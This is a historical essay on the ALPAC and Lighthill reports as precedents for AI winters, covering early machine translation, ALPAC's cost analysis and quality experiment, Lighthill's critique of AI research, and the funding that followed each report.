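# ALPAC and the Lighthill report as precedents for AI winters

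## The two reports and the idea of an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and confidence in it, fall sharply after researchers fail to deliver on large promises. Accounts of the earliest one usually name two expert reports among its causes. The first came from the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which concluded in November 1966 that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful translation by computer. The British applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote the second alone. He finished it in July 1972, and the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of university science in Britain, published it the next year. Lighthill saw some progress in practical automation and in computer studies of the brain, but very little in the robot-building that linked the two. Both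 reports went to public bodies that were funding the research and had to decide whether to continue.

### Machine translation and the 1954 demonstration

The idea of machine translation, the translation of text by computer, is nearly as old as the computer. The American mathematician Warren Weaver raised it in 1947, and his memorandum of July 1949 prompted the first projects, at the University of Washington, the University of California at Los Angeles, the RAND Corporation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 1952 the field was still so small that MIT invited everyone known to be interested to a single conference. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes how the conference won over one sceptical guest, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and had organised the simultaneous interpreting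 at the Nuremberg trials. Dostert was impatient with theory and wanted a working experiment, so he went to an old friend, Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM.

Scientists, officials and reporters saw the result at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Latin letters, onto cards. An IBM 701 computer read the cards and printed one English sentence every six or seven seconds. It translated more than sixty sentences, most of them short statements about chemistry, though the newspapers preferred the general ones, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

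The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Numerical tags on the dictionary entries triggered the rules. For example, "major general" in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* carried the tag 110, which made the machine look back for a tag 21. It found that tag on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule used the ending after the stem *ugl-* to choose between its two meanings, "coal" and "angle".

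Dostert conceded in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, but he forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. The next morning, Plumb wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), on the front page of the New York Times, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could handle. Hutchins thinks machine translation has probably never had wider or more influential publicity.

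The demonstration was genuine but much narrower than it looked. Hutchins (2004) points out in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the sample contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. The program did not analyse sentences into nouns, verbs and phrases. The linguists had written dictionary entries specifically to fit the general sentences, which were the ones the reporters liked. Adding more words would not have enabled the program to translate ordinary Russian, and the Georgetown group dropped the scheme a few months into its later, full-scale project. In Hutchins's view, Dostert's more important aim was to attract money. The first grant came only in June 1956, formally from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By then, Soviet researchers already had their own prototype.

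Russian was chosen because few Americans could read it and the Soviet Union was openly publishing a growing number of books, newspapers and technical journals. In a 1965 survey, Russian papers made up 14 percent of those in *Physics Abstracts*, more than French and German combined. American agencies wanted to know what was in such papers, and machine translation promised to spare them the search for people who could read Russian.

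By the early 1960s several groups had systems that could process real scientific articles, but the unedited output was hard to read. One system printed alternative translations side by side, as in "experiments on/in/at/to mammals", and left the reader to choose. The usual remedy was postediting, in which a person corrects the machine's text before anyone else sees it. The US Air Force ran a translation service this way at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Whether such a service counted as machine translation depended partly on the definition. ALPAC's strict definition required the computer to produce useful text with no human translation or editing. By that definition, the committee wrote, nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text.

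### The American committee

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had by then been paying for this research for about a decade. They had set up a joint group to coordinate their programmes, and the group wanted outside technical advice. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the foundation's director, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to form a committee. The agencies funded the committee, which first met in April 1964. This history comes from the preface to the committee's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966).

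John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired ALPAC. Its members also included the psychologist John Carroll and Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, whom Hutchins describes as an artificial intelligence researcher. The linguist Charles Hockett of Cornell resigned in December 1964, before the committee began writing its report, and another linguist, Eric Hamp of Chicago, joined two months later.

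Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation but had stopped, which Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, attributes to disillusionment with the field's progress. So nobody on the committee had a current translation project to defend. Their past work can be seen as a safeguard or as a source of bias. The two men knew from experience how such programs failed, which an ordinary panel of scientists would not have known, but they had also already made up their minds about the work.

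Seventeen people, including active researchers, appeared before the committee in four sessions between June 1964 and March 1965. The researchers included Paul Garvin, who had written the linguistic rules for the 1954 demonstration and now worked for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, his colleague Jules Mersel, Gilbert King of the Itek Corporation, and Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas. Most of those building translation systems came only to the last session. An earlier session dealt largely with human translation, and its speakers included a freelance translator, the president of the American Translators Association and the head of the government's main translation service. This mix of speakers fits the question the committee had settled on: how the government should get its translations and whether machines had any part in that.

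Pierce submitted the finished report in August 1965, with a letter saying that the evidence had "led us all to the same conclusions". The Academy took more than a year to publish it. A second Academy committee reviewed the report in March 1966 and worried that agencies that read only the report might also stop funding computational linguistics, the scientific study of language using computers. The committee asked Pierce for a separate statement supporting the field, which the Academy printed at the front. The report had only 34 pages of main text, followed by twenty appendices.

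### The British outsider

The SRC was receiving a growing number of grant applications for work described as artificial intelligence. This work drew on mathematics, engineering and biology, and the council's specialist boards each looked at a part of it. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers (named in McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*), decided to supplement their views with an independent assessment of the whole field by an outsider. He approached Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, was known for his work in fluid dynamics and had earlier directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical research centre.

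In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) set out to describe how the subject looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading, talking and exchanging letters, and he warned that the result was a "highly personal view". He deliberately left out a summary because he believed such a report was useful only to people who read all of it. The historian Jon Agar (2020), who has been through Lighthill's papers, reports in *What is science for?* that the bill for the work was £491.40, for thirty-nine full days at £12.60 a day.

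Lighthill consulted widely for so short a job. He thanked about fifty people, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the American founders of AI, and Donald Michie, who had built up the leading British centre at Edinburgh. McCarthy later observed in a review of the report that Lighthill named many authors but cited none of their papers, which makes it hard to tell how closely he had read them.

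It is unclear how independent Lighthill was. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted money for expensive American computers. The Edinburgh department was also quarrelling internally over administration and access to machines, according to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar claims more cautiously that the council gave "a preliminary steer" to an apparently independent inquiry. Agar's wording is safer because Lighthill could have been given a steer and still have reached his opinions honestly, and because Agar also finds that the criticisms followed from Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical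 problems.

The SRC published Lighthill's report as the opening piece of a "paper symposium", Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), which also included comments by four scientists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, said that he basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind with computers and was by then Michie's uneasy colleague, also basically agreed, with one reservation. Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for more money for computers. Unlike ALPAC's readers, Lighthill's readers could find the objections in the same volume as the report.

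### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI winter", in its present sense, first came to notice in 1984, after both reports had been published, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Businesses were then investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules, and some older researchers were nervous. The association held a panel on the danger, and its magazine printed the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

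The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, opened by describing a worst case that he did not expect to happen. Within five years, the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan's state-backed Fifth Generation computer project would come to nothing, every start-up would fail and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurry to rename their projects. McDermott said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", and added that someone had jokingly asked him whether a "nuclear winter" was what happened when funding for nuclear weapons stopped. The phrase "AI winter" was therefore already in use among his colleagues.

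Popular accounts often differ. An archived version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, for example, attributes the warning in Austin to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. Schank was on the panel and was its gloomiest speaker, though his own phrase in his opening talk was "dark ages". Minsky was not on the panel. He may have said something similar elsewhere at the meeting, but the transcript is poor support for crediting him.

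The same Wikipedia article describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Schank thought the press was irrelevant. He feared instead that the heads of large companies would set up AI groups with half-trained staff, get little from them, and complain to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that people whose expectations proved too high would mostly become better informed, and would keep paying as long as some of the systems were useful. His doubt is relevant to ALPAC and Lighthill because even when funders are disappointed, someone has to decide to cut the budget, and an expert report can give that person a reason.

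During the panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University raised the earlier hopes for automatic high-quality translation as a possible precedent. He rejected the comparison because he thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas and the AI of 1984 was sturdier. He expected an "AI dusk" at worst.

### The standard story and its dates

Later writers fitted the two reports into this cycle. The usual telling begins with promises, such as Dostert's three to five years for translation or the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". ALPAC then exposes the failure of translation, and American funding for it ends. Seven years later Lighthill does the same for AI as a whole. British support collapses, and American funders start asking harder questions. The two reports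 do share one subject, since Lighthill listed machine translation among the aims of AI and called its progress "very disappointing".

Writers disagree about when the first AI winter began. Some start it with ALPAC in 1966, which counts the loss of one application as a winter for the whole field. Others start it around 1974, just after Lighthill, and treat ALPAC as an early warning. Wikipedia, as quoted by Haigh, lists two major winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Haigh accepts only the later one. He thinks the 1970s winter is more a product of online summaries than of scholarly history. In a second column for Communications of the ACM, he says the real winter lasted two decades, beginning when the expert-systems bubble of the 1980s burst.

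## How each report reached its verdict

In the preface to its National Academy of Sciences report, ALPAC accepted two reasons for a government agency to fund research. The work could be in an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could clearly promise to produce early savings, improve performance or meet an operational need. The agencies had funded translation research mostly for practical ends, so the committee judged it on practical grounds. By that standard, a project could teach linguists a great deal and still fail, which is roughly what the committee thought had happened. It called the effect on linguistics by far the most important outcome of the work.

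ALPAC found no need that would justify machine translation on practical grounds, and saw no sense in trying "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government service that sent texts to specialists working from home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 more translators were registered for work with the employment service in Washington. No intelligence organisation the committee met was asking for more money for human translation, and witnesses said there were too few analysts to read more translations.

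Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only Russian documents and American government readers, and ignored commerce and industry. He is right, though the committee was answering the agencies that had consulted it. This narrow scope matters more when later readers, including Lighthill, treat the committee's answer as a verdict on machine translation in general.

### The price of raw output

Raw output, the machine's text without human correction, was cheap to produce and slow to read. To compare it fairly with human translation, the committee charged the machine for its readers' extra time:

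S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

S is the saving from using raw output, in dollars per 1,000 words. CH is the cost of human translation and CM the cost of machine translation. W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and TM and TH are the hours each reader needs to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation.

For CH the committee used the JPRS price, $21.60. For CM it used $7.63, mostly for typing in the Russian and running the computer. A reader's time cost $10 an hour, and 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in raw output. The equation then becomes S = 13.97 − 0.80N. Machine translation saves $13.97 per 1,000 words before anyone reads it, and each reader reduces that saving by 80 cents. With 17 readers it still saves 37 cents, but with 18 it loses 43 cents. One agency told the committee that it normally made 175 copies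 of a translation. With one reader per copy, the loss is about $126 per 1,000 words.

The arithmetic has a few errors. The committee divided a $12,000 salary by 220 working days and got $60 a day instead of $54.55. Correcting this moves the break-even point only to about 19 readers.

The reading time matters much more. The committee doubled it for raw output because people in an experiment by John Carroll, a committee member, had taken twice as long over machine translations. But they were reading and grading single sentences in random order, which is not how an analyst reads an article. ALPAC's main text also cited a 1965 study by David Orr and Victor Small of the American Institutes for Research, which tested people on translated documents and found that physics readers were only 21 percent slower with raw output.

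The committee did not put that figure into its equation, so the following sums are this report's own. If "21 percent slower" means reading takes 21 percent longer, TM is 0.0968 and the machine saves money up to about 83 readers. If it means people read 21 percent fewer words an hour, TM is about 0.101 and the machine saves money only up to about 66 readers. At 175 readers, the loss falls from $126 to between $15 and $23.

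So the verdict still holds at 175 readers, but by a much smaller margin than the committee's figures suggest. Comprehension scores strengthen the case against machine translation. Orr and Small's physics readers scored 29 percent lower with raw output, and ALPAC's formula has no term for misunderstanding. But 175 copies do not necessarily mean 175 readers, and fewer readers would weaken the case. ALPAC's example was an imaginary agency of 50 analysts, each reading 1,000 words of Russian a day for 220 days. Together they read 11 million words a year, exactly the amount the agency needed translated, so each text had one reader. With one reader per text, ALPAC's formula gives raw output a saving of about $145,000 a year. The committee considered small readerships, but thought there were too few such documents to justify a computer centre. It also admitted that it lacked much of the necessary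 data and presented its estimates "with diffidence".

Here are its estimates for supplying the imaginary agency for a year:

| Method | Quality, in the committee's view | Cost of 11 million Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| JPRS | Fair | $240,000 |
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
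| Postedited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Analysts who read Russian | Not rated | No translation cost |

ALPAC had a simpler case against postediting, the method the Air Force actually used. It cost far more than JPRS translation, and experts who compared samples preferred the JPRS text. An agency would also need posteditors who knew Russian, so it might as well hire a few more translators. In the committee's trial, eight translators found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. Hutchins complains that the main text nevertheless quoted at length from one translator who disliked it. The complaint is fair, but the cost comparison did not depend on that quotation.

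### Carroll's experiment

The committee had found that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so Carroll tried to devise one. He took four passages from a Russian book on machines and thought, each in six English versions, three by people and three by computers. He picked 36 sentences at random from each passage, 144 in all, and mixed the versions so that no rater saw more than one version of a sentence.

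Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science and no Russian, and another eighteen were English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Every rater graded all 144 sentences on two nine-point scales. For intelligibility, nine meant perfectly clear, and five meant that the general idea emerged "only after considerable study". Carroll tested fidelity indirectly. After reading a translated sentence, the rater saw the original, or a careful English version of it, and graded how much new information it added. If it added a lot, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

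The students gave the human translations mean intelligibility ratings of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The fidelity ratings and reading times followed almost the same pattern. Some individual machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every machine version was significantly worse on average than every human version. The raters knew that some translations came from machines but were not told which, though the untranslated words must often have revealed which ones.

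This is the best evidence in the report. It comes from only one book, but the gap is large and the method was careful. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) aimed to lay the foundations for a procedure that would work for any scientific translation. Carroll expected others to use the scales to track machine translation as it improved. ALPAC had only one set of ratings, which could show how bad machine translation was in the mid-1960s but not how quickly it was getting better.

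### From poor output to no prospect

To assess change over time, the committee compared recent machine translations with output from the Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954. It printed four recent systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed some sentences from 1954, such as "They prepare ammonite", and observed that the older samples were more readable.

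Hutchins says this comparison is perhaps a major flaw in ALPAC's method. The four recent systems were general, and they worked on text nobody had prepared for them, with no additions to their dictionaries. Two were still experimental. The 1954 program was designed for a small set of chosen sentences. ALPAC did say that the early text was "simple, or selected" and that such results had been deceptively encouraging. The comparison therefore works as a warning about the demonstration, but it is worthless as a measure of ten years' progress because the task had become so much harder.

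ALPAC had measured the current state of machine translation with some care, but its forecast rested mainly on expert opinion. Pierce had written to Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT. Yngve agreed that raw output was useless and that postediting was probably uneconomical. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the basic knowledge it required. The expert opinion assumed that a machine would first have to understand what it was translating, as Yngve had argued in a 1964 paper that the committee also quoted. ALPAC conceded that a sudden success was possible but thought it very unlikely.

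### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill divided the field according to the ultimate purpose of each kind of work. His argument depends on this division, and he made no measurements.

Category A, "advanced automation", covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or working out chemical structures. Category C covered computer-based study of the central nervous system, including psychology and brain anatomy. Lighthill put category B between them, with the letter standing for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in any useful activity, even one without a body, such as a chess program. He thought the main justification for such work was what it could contribute to automation and brain science.

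Even in automation, where Lighthill saw some progress, AI programs often did worse than conventional engineering. His example was an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with conventional methods, whose makers had to convince the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million times. McCarthy replied that such a system has radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, but that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI.

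Lighthill judged robot-building much more harshly. Distinguishing everyday objects took enormous amounts of computer time, and coordinating a mechanical hand and eye was proving very difficult. After some 25 years of work, chess programs played like good club amateurs. He saw no successful bridge between automation and brain science, so he doubted that AI was a single field and expected it to split.

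In the published symposium (Lighthill and colleagues), Sutherland objected to the definition of category B. He wanted the letter to stand for "basic" research, which would have its own aims and look for the general principles behind intelligent behaviour in any machine or animal. Michie compared experimental robots with wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics is the link between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, and that wind tunnels are equipment for testing it, not the link itself. McCarthy similarly complained in his review that the scheme had no place for what he considered the main scientific activity of AI, the study of problem-solving independently of both applications and brains.

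Lighthill's critics had a good case, because if robot-building matters only for what it gives to other fields, a reviewer can condemn it without asking whether it has discovered anything. Sutherland even argued that most of the borrowing was by the other fields, which took new ideas and programming languages from robot-builders. But Needham, who accepted the spirit of Lighthill's scheme, replied that many of those ideas were older than AI or had come from elsewhere in computing.

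The scheme may have come from Michie, Lighthill's chief opponent. Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar map in a study for the SRC published in 1965. It was shaped like a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the "bridge" between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

### The combinatorial explosion

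Lighthill gave one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program solving a puzzle has ten possible moves at each step. Looking six steps ahead means considering a million sequences, and looking twelve steps ahead means considering a million million. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill applied the same reasoning to knowledge, since the number of ways to combine facts grows faster as a program stores more of them.

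The known remedy was to use heuristics, rules that direct the search towards promising possibilities. Lighthill pointed out that people supplied these rules from their own experience. A chess program scored positions with a formula that people had written, so he credited them with its intelligence and the computer only with speed and reliability. Programs therefore succeeded on narrow problems when someone had built in a lot of knowledge about them. He reported a widespread view among those who had studied the work that it was unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a general-purpose program that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge.

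McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense, was a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs, which mostly went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, not by misjudging the final position.

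Sutherland thought it did not matter who supplied the heuristics, because learning how to express knowledge in a usable form was part of the research. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith". But he admitted that nobody could see how to make a program invent its own heuristics. Needham could name one general principle, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's theorem about guided search, but he doubted that there were many more.

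The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact about exhaustive search. It does not establish how far good guidance can reduce the search, or whether a machine could learn that guidance itself. Lighthill had shown why exhaustive search would fail, but his evidence that other approaches would also fail was that none had succeeded yet.

### Winograd's program

The hardest case for Lighthill was Terry Winograd's recent doctoral thesis at MIT, which described a program that conversed in ordinary English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. The program carried out commands to stack the blocks, answered questions about what it had done and queried orders that were impossible or ambiguous. Some researchers told Lighthill that the program had restored their faith in AI as a single subject.

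In a postscript, Lighthill praised the thesis warmly and agreed that the program could be called a robot, but he judged that the work contributed mainly to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, which he classed with brain research. He also noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for slow conversation about a tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider one.

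Sutherland objected that Winograd had drawn on about ten years of earlier work in the category Lighthill was condemning, including the programming languages that made the program possible. Lighthill's assessment is certainly lopsided here, because he counted the failures of robot-building against it but gave most of the credit for its best success to another category. Sutherland's objection does not answer Lighthill's separate doubt about larger worlds.

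### The second verdict's debt to the first

Lighthill's report describes machine translation as the most notorious disappointment in automation. As evidence, Lighthill cited ALPAC's 1966 report, which he called a "careful review" by the US National Academy of Sciences, and he added that nothing since had shaken its conclusion. Apart from a brief argument of his own that programs could use language only within small, well-described worlds, he was repeating ALPAC's finding, so the two reports are not independent evidence on this point.

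Lighthill also broadened ALPAC's finding. ALPAC had asked whether machines could supply American agencies with useful English versions of Russian papers more cheaply than people could. Lighthill used the answer as evidence about what computers could do with language, and left out the committee's praise for the linguistics that had come out of the work. Needham noticed the omission, and wrote that machine translation was a technological failure but that people were wrong to dismiss it as intellectually negligible, because its researchers had recognised early on that a program must handle grammar and meaning together.

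### How far Lighthill was on his own

Agar found a preliminary steer from the SRC, but Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes of "quite a strong steer" about what the council expected Lighthill to find. Lighthill's papers include a list of outside experts to consult and a letter to A. H. Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook could speak especially frankly about the Edinburgh department. Ten years later Lighthill wrote that the atmosphere his report created had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This shows that he welcomed the result, but not that he had intended it.

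The published text omits all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so outsiders could not check what he had told the council about Edinburgh. Michie asked whether the criticism of robots applied to British work and, if so, why Lighthill had neither said so plainly nor asked to see the robots when he visited. Michie also reported that Lighthill had not consulted McCarthy, Minsky or the other leading Americans, whose names were in his acknowledgements because he had read their work.

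### A committee's sums and one man's reading

ALPAC's report does not show how much its members disagreed before they agreed on a common view, whereas Lighthill spoke only for himself and his critics' replies were printed with his report. But the committee's mistakes were easier to find because it gave figures, so anyone can substitute a better reading time and recalculate the break-even point. Lighthill's report contains almost nothing to recalculate. To dispute his judgement that robot-building had failed, Sutherland and McCarthy had to review the whole subject and argue about its purpose.

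The two reports also applied different tests. ALPAC asked whether users needed machine translation at its price, and left open the possibility that the study of language deserved support on scientific grounds. Lighthill asked whether AI was a coherent field. He accepted practical use as a reason to fund automation, and knowledge for its own sake as a reason to fund brain research. He accepted neither as a reason to fund robot-building, which could earn support only by contributing to automation or brain research.

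## What happened to research money after each report

ALPAC recommended that the American government keep spending money on computers and language, in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, which agencies should fund as a science, including experiments in translation, with competent linguists judging the proposals. The second was practical studies to make human translation faster and cheaper, including tests of quality, better reference works and checks that somebody read the translations the government paid for.

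The committee particularly liked the computer aids at a West German military translation agency in Mannheim. Translators there underlined the English terms they wanted to look up, and a computer printed a glossary for that one document. In a trial, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66 percent longer on average than translators with the glossaries, who also made a third fewer errors.

ALPAC named no sum for this practical work. In a separate statement that the Academy's reviewers requested, Pierce proposed funding four or five centres for computational linguistics at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million a year in all. He thought the National Science Foundation (NSF) should pay.

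### The $20 million already spent

The National Academy of Sciences report put government support for machine translation research up to 1965 at $19,806,696. The Department of Defense provided $11.9 million, including $9.6 million from the Air Force. The NSF provided $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The CIA's real share was probably larger. Ross Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, told Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, that all the NSF money for Georgetown had come from the CIA.

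Hutchins thinks the total is misleading. It includes $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider directly related to translation, about $100,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. He also suspects that up to two thirds of the Air Force money went on computer equipment. He estimates that American translation research received $12 to 13 million. Subtracting the full two thirds and the smaller items would leave slightly less, about $11.8 million. Most of the correction depends on his guess about the Air Force, for which ALPAC listed yearly totals but no recipients.

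The agencies had spent an average of about $2 million a year over the previous decade, and Pierce wanted more than that for computational linguistics alone. If they had followed all the advice, they would have changed what they paid for without spending less.

### Cuts before the report

Nelson wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been losing faith in machine translation, and reducing its funds, for four or five years before the report. ALPAC's figures only partly support this. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but rose to just over $2 million in 1964, its highest level. The NSF's dated grants add up to about $650,000 for 1961 and about $1.5 million for the first half of 1964.

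Funding fell sharply the next year. Air Force support dropped to $680,000 in the 1965 fiscal year, and the NSF grants listed for the first half of 1965 come to only $538,000. Some grants covered more than one year, and the list may omit a few from late June, so the NSF's fall may look steeper than it was. The published report cannot have caused this fall, because the committee was still at work then and the Academy did not publish the report until November 1966. The agencies may have been waiting for the committee's advice, or may already have made up their minds.

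Many projects had also ended by then. The dates below come from Hutchins and *Machine Translation in North America*, a history of the American and Canadian projects.

| Group | End of its translation project |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | 1962 |
| University of Michigan | 1962 |
| National Bureau of Standards | 1963 |
| Georgetown University | No funding after 1963 |
| Harvard University | 1964 |
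| University of California, Berkeley | 1964 |
| IBM Research Center | 1966 |
| Bunker-Ramo | 1967 |
| Wayne State University | 1972 |
| University of Texas | 1975, revived in 1978 |

Six of the ten had stopped or lost their funding before ALPAC submitted its report. But groups did not always lose their funding when their translation projects ended. The NSF gave Harvard $240,500 in June 1964, the year its project ended.

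### After ALPAC

The evidence for the following years is mostly project dates and recollections, not budgets, but it points to a severe cut. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) wrote that the report had led the government to end nearly all support for machine translation research. He thought ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified, since scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had preferred machine translation when they had the choice. But he called the cut "timely", because the existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the time could offer.

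An official at Oak Ridge told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists there regularly used unedited machine translations, which were no cheaper than human ones but arrived much sooner, so the scientists probably valued speed. ALPAC's formula for unedited output did not include waiting time, though the committee discussed delays elsewhere in its report.

The agencies do not seem to have followed ALPAC's other main recommendation, to fund computational linguistics. Jonathan Slocum, who took over the Texas project in 1979, recalls that funders reduced or eliminated support for language processing in general, and that colleagues blamed the builders of translation systems for the cuts (Slocum, in *Later Years*). After he presented his first paper on translation, at a conference in 1980, two audience members screamed at him for the whole question period. Slocum was not in the field in 1966 and learned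 about the cuts only later, so his account is less reliable on funding than on the stigma attached to translation work.

Martin Kay worked at the RAND Corporation under David Hays, a member of ALPAC. Kay (2005) says in *A Life of Language* that translation research stopped and the call for scientific work "almost got lost". He was also present when a small group met in Hays's office and chose the name "computational linguistics" for the science they hoped to see funded. So Hays had an interest in what replaced translation research, although he no longer had a translation project to defend.

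Some American support survived because individual military offices disagreed with the committee. The Office of Naval Research supported Harry Josselson's group at Wayne State. Zbigniew Pankowicz, an official at the Air Force's research centre in Rome, New York, wrote a memorandum accusing ALPAC of poor analysis, a "hostile and vindictive attitude" and the concealment of favourable data. Josselson (1971) quotes it at length in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*.

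Pankowicz then oversaw a new Air Force study of whether fully automatic, high-quality translation was possible. The Air Force gave the contract to Winfred Lehmann and Rolf Stachowitz, who led the translation project at Texas, and twenty consultants helped them. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* recommended more research because "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". The study is a useful comparison with ALPAC because it also had official backing and expert advisers. However, Lehmann and Stachowitz stood to gain from their own recommendation, and Pankowicz had already rejected ALPAC's. The favourable report did not secure the field's future, since the Texas project stopped in 1975 and resumed three years later with funding from the German company Siemens.

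According to Hutchins (2014), ALPAC had a great impact in Europe and the Soviet Union, but research also continued in Canada, France and Germany. A Soviet information-science journal published a reply saying that the committee's findings might suit American conditions but were not relevant to the Soviet Union. A Moscow institute had been working since 1964 on a system to translate American patents into Russian.

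The US Air Force had a machine translation system called Systran by 1970, so it went on using machine translation after research money had become scarce. The Commission of the European Communities had a Systran system by 1976. Systran's developer, Peter Toma, had left the Georgetown project in 1962 to found his own company, and one of the four poor translations that ALPAC printed came from an earlier system of his. ALPAC's report probably turned a decline that had already begun into a long shortage of research money in the United States, but it did not end the work everywhere.

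### Britain after Lighthill

The effect of Lighthill's report is harder to measure. According to the usual account, which the archived Wikipedia article on AI winters repeats, the report led to the dismantling of British AI research outside Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. But the places that survived included Edinburgh and Sussex, which had been the two main British centres before the report.

The clearest loss was in robotics at Edinburgh, where Michie's group had recently got a robot called Freddy to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Lighthill had condemned this kind of work, and it lost its support. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI research into a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and a separate, smaller research unit for Michie. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year.

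Lighthill was only partly responsible for this. The Edinburgh researchers were already quarrelling before he wrote his report, and he may have settled a dispute that would have divided the group anyway. AI research at Edinburgh also continued after the reorganisation. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues there produced an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which researchers in other countries adopted.

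Large-scale public money returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a British plan for computing research. Its budget was about £350 million over five years. The government was to provide £200 million and industry the rest. Comparing the total with the SRC's earlier AI grants would exaggerate the recovery, because Alvey also paid for work on microchips, software engineering and user interfaces. Its AI section was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

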